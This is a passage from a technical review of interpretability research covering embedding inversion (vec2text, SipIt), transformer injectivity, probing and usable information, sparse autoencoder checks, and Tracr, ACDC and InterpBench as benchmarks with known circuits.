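### Counterfactual text with a control

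Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, did include it. They studied edits that remove or change a person's gender in the embedding of a short biography. Their embedding model, GTR-base, has no built-in decoder, so they trained an inverter, a separate model that recovers text from embeddings. If $e$ is the encoder, $g$ the inverter and $f$ the edit, the counterfactual version of a text $s$ is

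$$s' = g(f(e(s))),$$

and the control is $g(e(s))$, the same text encoded and decoded with no edit.

They tested three edits. LEACE makes the smallest change to the embeddings that prevents any linear classifier from predicting gender better than by always guessing the more common one. MiMiC moves the embeddings of one gender so that their mean and covariance match those of the other. MiMiC+ then pushes them further in the same direction.

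Human readers judged 82% of the originally female biographies to be about men after the MiMiC edit, compared with 3% before. For the originally male biographies, the share judged to be about women rose from 10% to 86%.

To find out what else had changed, Avitan and colleagues counted words in thousands of decoded biographies and ranked each word $w$ by

$$\log \frac{p(w \mid \text{edited and decoded})}{p(w \mid \text{decoded without an edit})}.$$

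The denominator matters because the inverter changes texts even when nobody edits the embedding. It altered numbers and places. A classifier that predicts a person's profession was 86.4% accurate when trained on the original biographies but 81.5% accurate when trained on the decoded ones.

Pronouns and first names changed most, as expected. But "developer" also became more common when women were changed to men, and "Dr." often became "Ms." when men were changed to women. One biography described Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who handled "a variety of different issues". After MiMiC+, it described "Ms. Barry", who practised family law, including child custody.

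Avitan and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the embeddings encode gender partly through stereotypes. But the inverter could also produce these changes, and the control doesn't rule this out because it accounts only for errors that the inverter makes regardless of gender. If the vector specifies a female lawyer but is vague about her field, an inverter trained on real biographies may fill in a field common among female lawyers. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the edit's effects from the inverter's.

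After LEACE, which is supposed to erase gender, the share of originally female biographies that readers judged to be about men rose from 11% to 66%. This is more likely because the inverter was guessing than because LEACE turns women into men, which is what the decoded text alone might suggest. English biographies need pronouns, so an inverter with too little information about gender has to guess. The guess isn't always "he", since "ms" and "she's" became more common in the originally male biographies.

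Random sampling can also change a text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in ordinary language models. Sampling a word is equivalent to adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the word with the highest total. They inferred which random numbers could have produced a given text, then reused them in the edited model, so that any difference in the text came from the edit. They found that common edits still had considerable side effects.

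### Three checks and a worked example

A decoder makes at least three checks on an SAE possible. One can remove a feature and read what disappears, compare a steered vector with the embedding of a sentence edited by hand, or decode the SAE's reconstruction to see what it lost. Here is an invented example in which a latent has only four numbers:

$$e(\text{The cat slept}) = (4, 0, 3, 2), \qquad e(\text{The dog slept}) = (0, 4, 3, 2).$$

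Suppose that an SAE has learned three directions, each of length 1:

$$\text{cat} = (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), \quad \text{dog} = (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0), \quad \text{sleep} = (0, 0, 0, 1).$$

It rebuilds the cat sentence exactly, as five parts "cat" and two parts "sleep".

**Removing a feature.** Subtracting the five units of "cat" leaves $(0, 0, 0, 2)$. If this decodes to "Someone slept", the label passes, because the cat is gone and the sleeping remains. But the decoder has to write some subject, and it might guess "The dog slept" or even "The cat slept", as the inverter had to guess after LEACE. Comparing the probability of "cat" before and after the removal is therefore safer than relying on a single decoded sentence. The control should remove another active feature of about the same size, since the ELF-B results suggest that random noise of that size would be too gentle.

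**Comparing with a hand-edited sentence.** Adding five parts "dog" to the cat sentence gives $(4, 4, 6, 2)$. This vector still contains "cat", so it is 5 away from the vector of the real dog sentence, hardly closer than the unedited cat sentence, which is 5.7 away. A decoder that has to pick one animal might still write "The dog slept", which would make the edit look successful. Subtracting "cat" as well gives $(0, 4, 3, 2)$, exactly the vector of the dog sentence.

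**Decoding the reconstruction.** Now suppose the SAE can use only one feature per sentence. Its best reconstruction is $(4, 0, 3, 0)$, which preserves 86% of the vector's squared length but loses the verb. Shin and Kim take their explained variance of 0.93 to mean that the SAE preserves the essential meaning of the embeddings. In this example, the SAE loses half the sentence despite a similar score. Because the decoder makes errors of its own, a test should compare the decoded reconstruction with the decoded original vector rather than with the original sentence.

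The details an SAE is most likely to lose are probably those that a long sentence mentions only once. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) studied embedding models that, like SONAR, average one vector per token. Averaging the vectors also averages the features' activities, so a feature active on a single token is ten times weaker in a sentence of 50 tokens than in one of 5. An SAE that keeps only the strongest features may therefore drop it from the longer sentence. In a real encoder, attention can spread a detail over several tokens, which would reduce this effect. Tehenan and colleagues checked their dictionaries against grammatical labels and did not decode any embeddings into text.

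None of these studies reports all three checks. Avitan and colleagues come closest to the removal check, but they used LEACE, which erases a direction computed from labelled examples rather than an SAE feature. Shin and Kim removed an SAE feature and judged the effect by search. The Notion project decoded steered vectors, but its write-up doesn't compare them with the embeddings of hand-edited sentences or show a decoded reconstruction. All three checks could be run on SONAR, since its encoder and decoder are public and Pochinkov and Darmawan have released their SAEs.

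### Why several dictionaries can pass

A feature that passes these checks supports the content claim that the latent carries information about cats and that this direction changes it. If the same direction works in many different sentences, it also supports a format claim. SONAR's position shifts would not pass that test, because they failed when the filler word changed. The checks also show something about how the decoder uses the information, but a Large Concept Model given the same vectors might use it differently or ignore it.

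Passing doesn't show that the dictionary is the right one. In the invented example, another SAE might learn four directions:

$$\text{cat} = (1, 0, 0, 0), \quad \text{dog} = (0, 1, 0, 0), \quad \text{animal} = (0, 0, 1, 0), \quad \text{sleep} = (0, 0, 0, 1).$$

It also rebuilds the cat sentence exactly, as four parts "cat", three parts "animal" and two parts "sleep". Swapping four parts "cat" for four parts "dog" gives the vector of the dog sentence, just as before. Removing "cat" now leaves $(0, 0, 3, 2)$, which might decode to "An animal slept". This also passes, because the sentence doesn't mention a cat.

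The two dictionaries differ in whether being an animal is part of "cat" or a separate feature, and the decoder can't show which is correct. A penalty on total activity would lead an SAE to learn the three-direction dictionary, because its activities add up to 7 instead of 9. This would happen even if every model that uses these vectors treats "animal" as a separate quantity.

Real dictionaries vary in the same way. When O'Neill and colleagues trained larger SAEs on the same embeddings, some features reappeared almost unchanged, others split into narrower topics, and a few had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design favours certain kinds of concept, so no single design will find them all. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data.

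The four SONAR SAEs would be well suited to measuring how much this matters. All have 16,384 features and a similar number active, so one could find the cat feature in each, remove it from the same thousand sentences and compare the decoded texts. If the texts from one SAE still mention an animal and those from another mention "someone" instead, then what counts as the cat feature depends on the choice of SAE. Agreement would be more encouraging, but all four designs are based on the assumption that a sentence vector is a sum of a few directions, so they could share any error it causes.

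## Recovering text from embeddings and hidden states

SONAR has a decoder that was trained along with its encoder. Most embedding models have no decoder, but researchers can often recover the text from their vectors. For the hidden states of language models, a theorem from 2025 implies that different prompts almost surely produce different states. The recovery methods search for a text that produces the given vector, and using them doesn't require knowing what the individual numbers in the vector mean.

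If a vector contains the whole text, it also contains everything that follows from the text. A claim such as "this vector encodes the grammar of the sentence" is then true before anyone tests it, which limits what decoded text can test.

### Guess, re-embed, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked whether storing only the embeddings of a document keeps its text private. Their method, vec2text, treats the embedding model $\phi$ as a black box. Given a vector $e$, it looks for the text whose own embedding points in the most similar direction:

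$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Vec2text can't try every possible text, so it uses two trained models to guide the search. The first writes a guess from $e$ alone. Vec2text embeds that guess to get $\hat{e}$, and the second model, the corrector, receives $e$, $\hat{e}$, the difference $e - \hat{e}$ and the words of the guess. The corrector writes a better guess, and the loop repeats for up to 50 rounds. The strongest version uses beam search, which keeps the several candidate texts whose embeddings are closest to $e$ in each round.

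One test sentence was about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birth date and town. The second had the right year and profession but still gave the wrong day and a town called "Egeland", even though its cosine similarity with the target was already 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

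The share of texts that vec2text recovered exactly depended heavily on their length and on the amount of search:

| Embedding model | Tokens | First guess (%) | 50 rounds (%) | 50 rounds with beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 32 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Little of vec2text's success comes from its decoder filling gaps in the vector with plausible text. The method did almost as well when its first guess was a string of random tokens. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector without the embedding of its own guess as input, exact recovery after 50 rounds fell from 52.0% to 4.2%. Vec2text also recovered 89% of the full names in a set of clinical notes. Other researchers had inserted these fake names, so a language model could not have guessed them from the context.

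Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the embedding cut vec2text's BLEU score to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only about 2%. The drop in BLEU doesn't show how much information the noise destroyed, because vec2text was trained only on clean embeddings, and Morris and colleagues note that training on noisy ones might help it.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to newer commercial models. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions of 60 to 80 characters, ignoring capitalization, and 24.5% of general instructions. They suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have helped with the health texts, in which case some of the recovery came from common wording the decoder had learned.

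They recovered only 14.8% of the health texts from GTR-base. This is not necessarily a failure to replicate the 92%, because they used only five rounds and no beam search, and their training data and test texts were different.

### One prompt, one hidden state

A map is injective, or one-to-one, if no two inputs share an output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this is almost surely true of the map from prompts to hidden states in decoder-only transformers, the kind that predicts each token from the ones before it. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final layer's vector at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. With probability one,

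$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta).$$

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. The activation function GELU meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it has a corner at zero.

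The proof starts with two different prompts and the squared distance between their states:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert_2^2.$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A randomly chosen point almost surely misses such a set, as it would a thin curve on a sheet of paper. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough to show that the function is not zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by hand. For example, if the prompts first differ at a position before the last, they make an attention head copy the token at that position into the last state. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, random weights almost surely separate all of them.

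The weights still almost surely avoid collisions after training, because a step of gradient descent does not map any region of weight space with positive volume onto a set of measure zero.

Because the proof begins with random weights, the theorem also covers untrained transformers, which encode their whole prompt just as surely as trained ones do.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in real models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts and found no collisions among about 5 billion pairs. The smallest distance between states in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620, far above their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly code snippets that differed only in blank lines at the end. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states.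 They again found no collisions, this time among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended it to every layer but cautioned that it does not strictly cover training in finite precision or with common techniques such as gradient clipping. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, he found no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits he found a few, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights rather than the activations, so the activations could still take many more values.

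The idealised model is lossless, but a real machine rounds the hidden state, so some long prompts must share the same one. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or nearly 17 bits per token, so there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible states. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, and ordinary texts may never share a state.

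### SipIt

The theorem guarantees that the last state identifies the prompt but gives no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave that problem open. Their algorithm, SipIt, instead uses the hidden states at every position in some layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token, tries candidates for the second position, and so on. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, this takes at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ checks.

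SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It uses gradients to decide which candidate tokens to try first. Trying them in random order also recovered every token but took more than an hour per prompt.

This procedure would work just as well if the states had no readable structure. Suppose the state at each position were replaced with a cryptographic hash of the text so far, which is designed to have no such structure. One could still recover the text by hashing candidates until one matched.

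Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails, which is right except that rounding can lose information. They also see injectivity as a sound foundation for probing. That is harder to accept, because if information about the whole prompt is always present, we don't learn that it is there from a successful probe.

### Why "the latent encodes X" comes for free

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already made this argument about BERT, an earlier language model. Let $T$ be a property, such as a word's part of speech, and $R$ a latent. The mutual information

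$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

is the number of bits of uncertainty about $T$ that knowing $R$ removes. By the data-processing inequality, computing something from a variable cannot add information about $T$. Now let $S$ be the text and $e$ a one-to-one encoder with inverse $e^{-1}$. Applying the inequality twice gives

$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;e(S)) \;\ge\; I\left(T;e^{-1}(e(S))\right) = I(T;S).$$

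Because the two ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, the latent carries exactly as much information about $T$ as the text does, whatever $T$ is. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that no two embeddings coincide. Nikolaou's theorem later established the corresponding result for decoder-only models.

A vector can contain the answer to a sum before the model prints it, even in a network with random weights. The prompt "12 + 35 =" determines the answer 47, so if the state at "=" after the first layer determines the prompt, it also determines 47.

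Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can train. They add that a perfect probe would give insight into language but not into the representation.

Real probes are far from perfect, as experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show. They estimated how much information BERT's vectors contain about parts of speech, compared with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory BERT's vectors can't contain less. In practice the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. Such experiments partly measure how easy the information is to extract, and the researchers call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

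### A light with two switches

A small example separates the presence of information from its layout. A hallway light has a switch upstairs and another downstairs, and it is on when exactly one of them is up. Four sentences describe the possible positions, such as "The upstairs switch is up and the downstairs switch is down." None mentions the light. An encoder turns each sentence into two numbers, $(a, b)$, which are 1 for up and 0 for down:

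| Upstairs | Downstairs | Latent | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | (0, 0) | off |
| down | up | (0, 1) | on |
| up | down | (1, 0) | on |
| up | up | (1, 1) | off |

The code is one-to-one, so a decoder can recover every sentence exactly. A lookup table with four entries can also map each latent to the correct state of the light. If the sentences are equally common, the latent carries one bit of information about the light, which is enough to determine its state.

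A linear probe gives each latent a score $s_{ab} = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and converts it into a probability that the light is on. Whatever the weights,

$$s_{00} + s_{11} = s_{01} + s_{10}.$$

The two "off" latents always have the same total score as the two "on" latents. The usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the right answer, is lowest when all the weights are zero. The trained probe then answers 50% every time, which is no better than chance. (A probe that optimises accuracy directly can get three of the four right, but never all four.)

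A second encoder produces $(a, a \oplus b)$, where $a \oplus b$, the exclusive-or, is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. This code is also one-to-one and decodes to the same four sentences. A linear probe can read the light directly from the second number, but does no better than chance on the downstairs switch. Decoding gives the same text for both encoders, so it can't be used to tell which one has a direction for the light.

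Recovering the text also can't show what a later computation uses. If the rest of the system answers questions only about the upstairs switch, it needs only the first number, and the light doesn't affect its output under either encoder.

### Limiting the reader

One remedy for a probe powerful enough to find anything is to limit its power. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well probes could learn meaningless labels. They randomly assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained probes to predict these tags from the vectors of ELMo, another early language model.

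A small neural network got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones, while a linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores, which is 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe. Both did about equally well on the real tags, but the network could have done so largely by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The lookup table for the light has a selectivity of zero because it can fit any labels on four latents.

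Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises probes for memorising words, which is part of knowing a language. That is a good reason not to choose probes by selectivity alone. Selectivity is still useful evidence about format, because a weak probe that can't memorise much must rely on how the vectors are arranged.

If an encoder is one-to-one, its vectors encode properties with low selectivity as well as those with high selectivity. Selectivity therefore can't distinguish the properties such vectors encode from ones they don't, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

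A useful control has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main results outperformed this control, and the average AUROC margin for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.284.

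Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit into the definition of information itself. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but it is of no use to someone who can't break the code. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of readers allowed. The lowest average loss that any of them can approach when predicting $Y$ from $X$ is

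$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right],$$

and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss for readers that don't see $X$. The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers the loss, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information, which is 1 bit about the light for both encoders. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, the first encoder gives 0 bits and the second gives 1.

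Pimentel's argument fails for usable information because processing can add to it, which violates the data-processing inequality. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a message. The claim "the latent encodes X" can therefore be false, provided it names a class of readers.

Which readers should count depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model uses some information, the relevant reader is the rest of the model. A linear probe roughly approximates this reader, because transformer layers also begin by taking weighted sums of their input. But the layers then apply nonlinear operations, so a model may use information that a linear probe can't find.

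### Readable but unused

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces*, call the ability to reconstruct a sentence from its vector the foundation for interpretability. Their definition of an interpretable space also requires simple operations on vectors to match operations on sentences, such as merging two sentences into one. Reconstruction shows that a vector carries what the text says, which is a content claim. It doesn't test format claims, such as whether vector operations match sentence operations, or use claims about whether a model uses the information. There is good evidence that models carry information they don't use.

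Hewitt and Liang's control task is the clearest case of a probe recovering information that the model doesn't use. They assigned random tags to words after ELMo had finished training, so ELMo can't have been using the tags, yet a probe predicted them with 92.8% accuracy.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage, but the final states in Llama-3.1-8B were all at least 6.227 apart. Each state therefore identified its passage, even though the passage did not change the predicted word. The passage might still affect later words or the probabilities of less likely ones.

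In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the properties that a linear classifier, or probe, can read from its hidden states. They trained a probe to read a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer read the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words, compared with removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it badly, but removing phrase boundaries, which a probe could also read well, made almost no difference.

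Removing a few dozen directions from a vector of 768 numbers probably still leaves different texts with different vectors, so information about the property remains in Shannon's sense. If BERT performs just as well after the removal, it doesn't need the property in linearly readable form, though later layers could still get it in some other way. A drop in performance may come from the loss of another property that shares the same directions.

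## Transformers compiled from known programs

The results of the experiments on BERT could not be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows which properties its later layers depend on. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler, also called Tracr, that turns a program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Researchers can then compare any claim about what the transformer computes with the program.

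### From a program to weights

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately and becomes a feed-forward layer, which also processes each token's vector separately. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions and becomes an attention head. The select step specifies which positions each position reads from, and the aggregate step averages the values at those positions.

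This program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")                  # 1 where the token is x, otherwise 0
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)    # this position and all earlier ones
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)     # average of is_x over those positions
```

For the input "x a c x", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node per operation and lists every value each node can take. It then builds a block of weights for each node, which in this example means a feed-forward block for `is_x` and an attention head for `frac_prevs`. It arranges the blocks in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable has its own subspace of the residual stream, which is orthogonal to all the others and stays the same in every layer. Finally, Tracr assembles the blocks into ordinary weight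 matrices.

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. After the final layer, the stream for "x a c x" includes these values:

| Dimension | x | a | c | x | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input embedding |
| `tokens:a` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input embedding |
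| `indices:1` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input embedding |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | first feed-forward layer |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | second attention layer |

The attention head does the averaging. By default, it gives a score of 100 to each selected position and 0 to the others. A special token at the start of the input gets 50, so it receives attention only if the program selects nothing. At "c" the program selects three positions, and the softmax function turns each of their scores into a weight of

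$$\frac{e^{100}}{3e^{100} + e^{50} + e^{0}} \approx \frac{1}{3}.$$

The head averages `is_x` with these weights, which gives (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and writes the result to `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer and the last feed-forward layer do nothing and exist only because Tracr's layers come in pairs.

### Two copies of the same information

After the first feed-forward layer, `tokens:x` and `is_x` hold the same number at every position of every input. A probe could therefore read either one perfectly, and no measure of information can show which one the attention head uses. The weights show that the head reads only `is_x`. Setting `is_x` to zero at that point turns every fraction into zero, while setting `tokens:x` to zero changes nothing.

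A text decoder would return "x a c x" after every layer, whether or not the model had started to compute fractions. A compiled model comes with its mechanism, which makes use claims checkable. It also makes format claims checkable, because Tracr fixes the direction that holds each variable. (Synthetic activations with planted features have known directions too, but no later layers that use them.)

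### ACDC on two compiled programs

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used two Tracr models to test methods for finding circuits. A circuit is the set of components and connections that a model uses to perform a task. The true circuit has 10 connections for the running fraction and 15 for a program that reverses a list.

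Their method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole model and works back from the output. At each connection, it replaces the value passing through with another one, such as the value from a different input. Let $H$ be the circuit so far, $H'$ the same circuit without the connection, and $D$ the distance between a circuit's output and the full model's. ACDC drops the connection if

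$$D(H') - D(H) < \tau,$$

where a higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and head importance scoring ranks components by their gradients. The scores are AUROCs, which measure how well each method distinguishes true connections from false ones.

| Method | Fraction, values from other inputs | Fraction, zeros | Reversal, values from other inputs | Reversal, zeros |
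|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| Head importance | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it used values from other inputs. Replacing values this way can fail because two inputs may share the values that matter. Conmy and colleagues also had to randomise the position embeddings, because otherwise ACDC missed components that depend only on position. The scores below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, may partly reflect how they drew the curves. They interpolated pessimistically between the circuits that a method found, which lowers the score of a method that finds only a few distinct ones.

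In ordinary language models, zeros were the worse choice. ACDC scored 0.869 with values from other inputs and 0.539 with zeros on GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with "Anna". Switching to zeros also lowered its scores on two other circuits, from 0.982 to 0.906 and from 0.853 to 0.701. Someone who tuned ACDC only on the compiled models would have chosen the worse setting for GPT-2.

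The answer keys for ordinary models are less certain than those for compiled ones because researchers worked them out by hand. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) found that some components outside the published IOI circuit affect GPT-2's output more than some components inside it.

Conmy and colleagues also found a systematic error in ACDC by building a tiny model by hand. The model computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, which is 1 if $x$ or $y$ is 1. When both are 1, removing $x$ leaves the output at 1, so ACDC drops $x$. Removing $y$ as well would change the output to 0, so ACDC keeps $y$. It therefore finds only one of the model's two inputs. Head importance scoring found neither, because changing either input slightly doesn't affect the output.

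### The trouble with tidy weights

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) is a benchmark of 121 programs compiled into transformers, including one that replaces each number in a list with the parity of its position. Thurnherr and Scheurer checked each compiled model against a Python function on 1,000 inputs. They had hoped that language models would write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, even with five attempts at each, so they wrote many by hand. The GPT-4-turbo result is now mainly of historical interest.

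A more lasting problem is that compiled weights are very different from learned ones. Most of them are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, which makes them easy to read. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network on about 533,000 random programs and their compiled weights. Given the weights of a new compiled model, the network produced a program with the same behaviour 73% of the time. They caution that learned weights are dense and far less structured. An interpretability method might likewise succeed on compiled models only because their weights are so sparse and structured. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar rather than a full validation.

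Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix that projects the residual stream into fewer dimensions and left all the other weights fixed. The loss penalised wrong outputs and any change in each layer's output from the original model. The running-fraction model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own dimensions, the unneeded tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, and the position variables overlapped, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

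For a sorting program, though, compression made the source program a less reliable ground truth. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original model's. The original model has a separate dimension for each position a number might move to, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number. A correct description of this new format would be judged wrong if checked against the program.

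### Training a network to follow a program

To make more realistic models, Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers by gradient descent to carry out the same steps as a compiled model. InterpBench contains 86 of these models, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

The training relies on interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. If the running-fraction model is given the input "x a c x" but its `is_x` values are replaced with those from "c x x a", which are 0, 1, 1, 0, the output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new transformer has a feed-forward layer assigned to `is_x`. Making the same replacement in that layer's output should change the fractions in the same way, and one loss term penalises any difference.

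With that term alone, components with no assigned variable could still affect the answer. A second term, the strictness loss, swaps the activations of those components and penalises any change from the correct output. A third term trains the model to answer correctly without interventions. The method is called strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). For the 16 main models based on programs, Gupta and colleagues continued training until both kinds of swap had the right effect on every validation example.

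The weights of SIIT models look more natural than those of Tracr models. For the running fraction, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weight histograms of an ordinarily trained model and the Tracr model was 6.87, compared with 0.16 for the SIIT model. This is weak evidence of realism, since shuffling all the weights in a matrix would leave its histogram unchanged. In a better test, Gupta and colleagues replaced the components that ACDC rejected with their average activations and measured accuracy at different thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the results for ordinary models had a correlation of 0.80 with those for SIIT models and 0.57 with those for Tracr models.

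This realism makes the ground truth less exact. The strictness loss allows components outside the circuit to contribute to the output as long as their contribution is constant, and setting them to zero removes that constant. In a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. When Gupta and colleagues simultaneously replaced every component outside the running-fraction model's circuit with its average, almost no outputs stayed within 0.05 of their original values. Only 84.1% stayed within 0.25, which is a large tolerance for a fraction between 0 and 1.

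They point out that such drastic edits can push any model into unfamiliar states. But the original training swapped only one outside component at a time, so it didn't train the model to cope with losing all of them. For 69 later models, they swapped a random half of the outside components together.

Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main models. ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons had found little difference. The weakest method was edge attribution patching (EAP), which avoids testing connections one at a time by estimating the effect of each swap from a gradient:

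$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is the replacement and $m$ is the measure of performance. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between $a$ and $a'$, and its scores were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's. The gradients in SIIT models were very small, possibly because of the long training, so EAP's poor result may come from how these models are made.

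### Grading explanations

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 of the InterpBench models to test whether agents can work out what each component of a known circuit does. The researchers used the programs to give each of 163 components one of five roles and a short description. In the running-fraction model, for example, a feed-forward layer is an "indicator" and an attention head is an "aggregator". An agent receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs, proposes a role for each component, and tests its proposals by intervening on the model.

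The best agents got 79% of the roles and 83% of the task descriptions right, but an agent could guess many of the tasks from the examples without looking inside the model. The role counts suggest that every attention head is either an aggregator or a router. If so, labelling every head an aggregator and every feed-forward layer a "mapper", the most common role, would score 64%. The written descriptions of components are harder to guess, and the best agent scored 0.59 out of 1 on those. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and failed more often because their test plans were incomplete or their code did not run.

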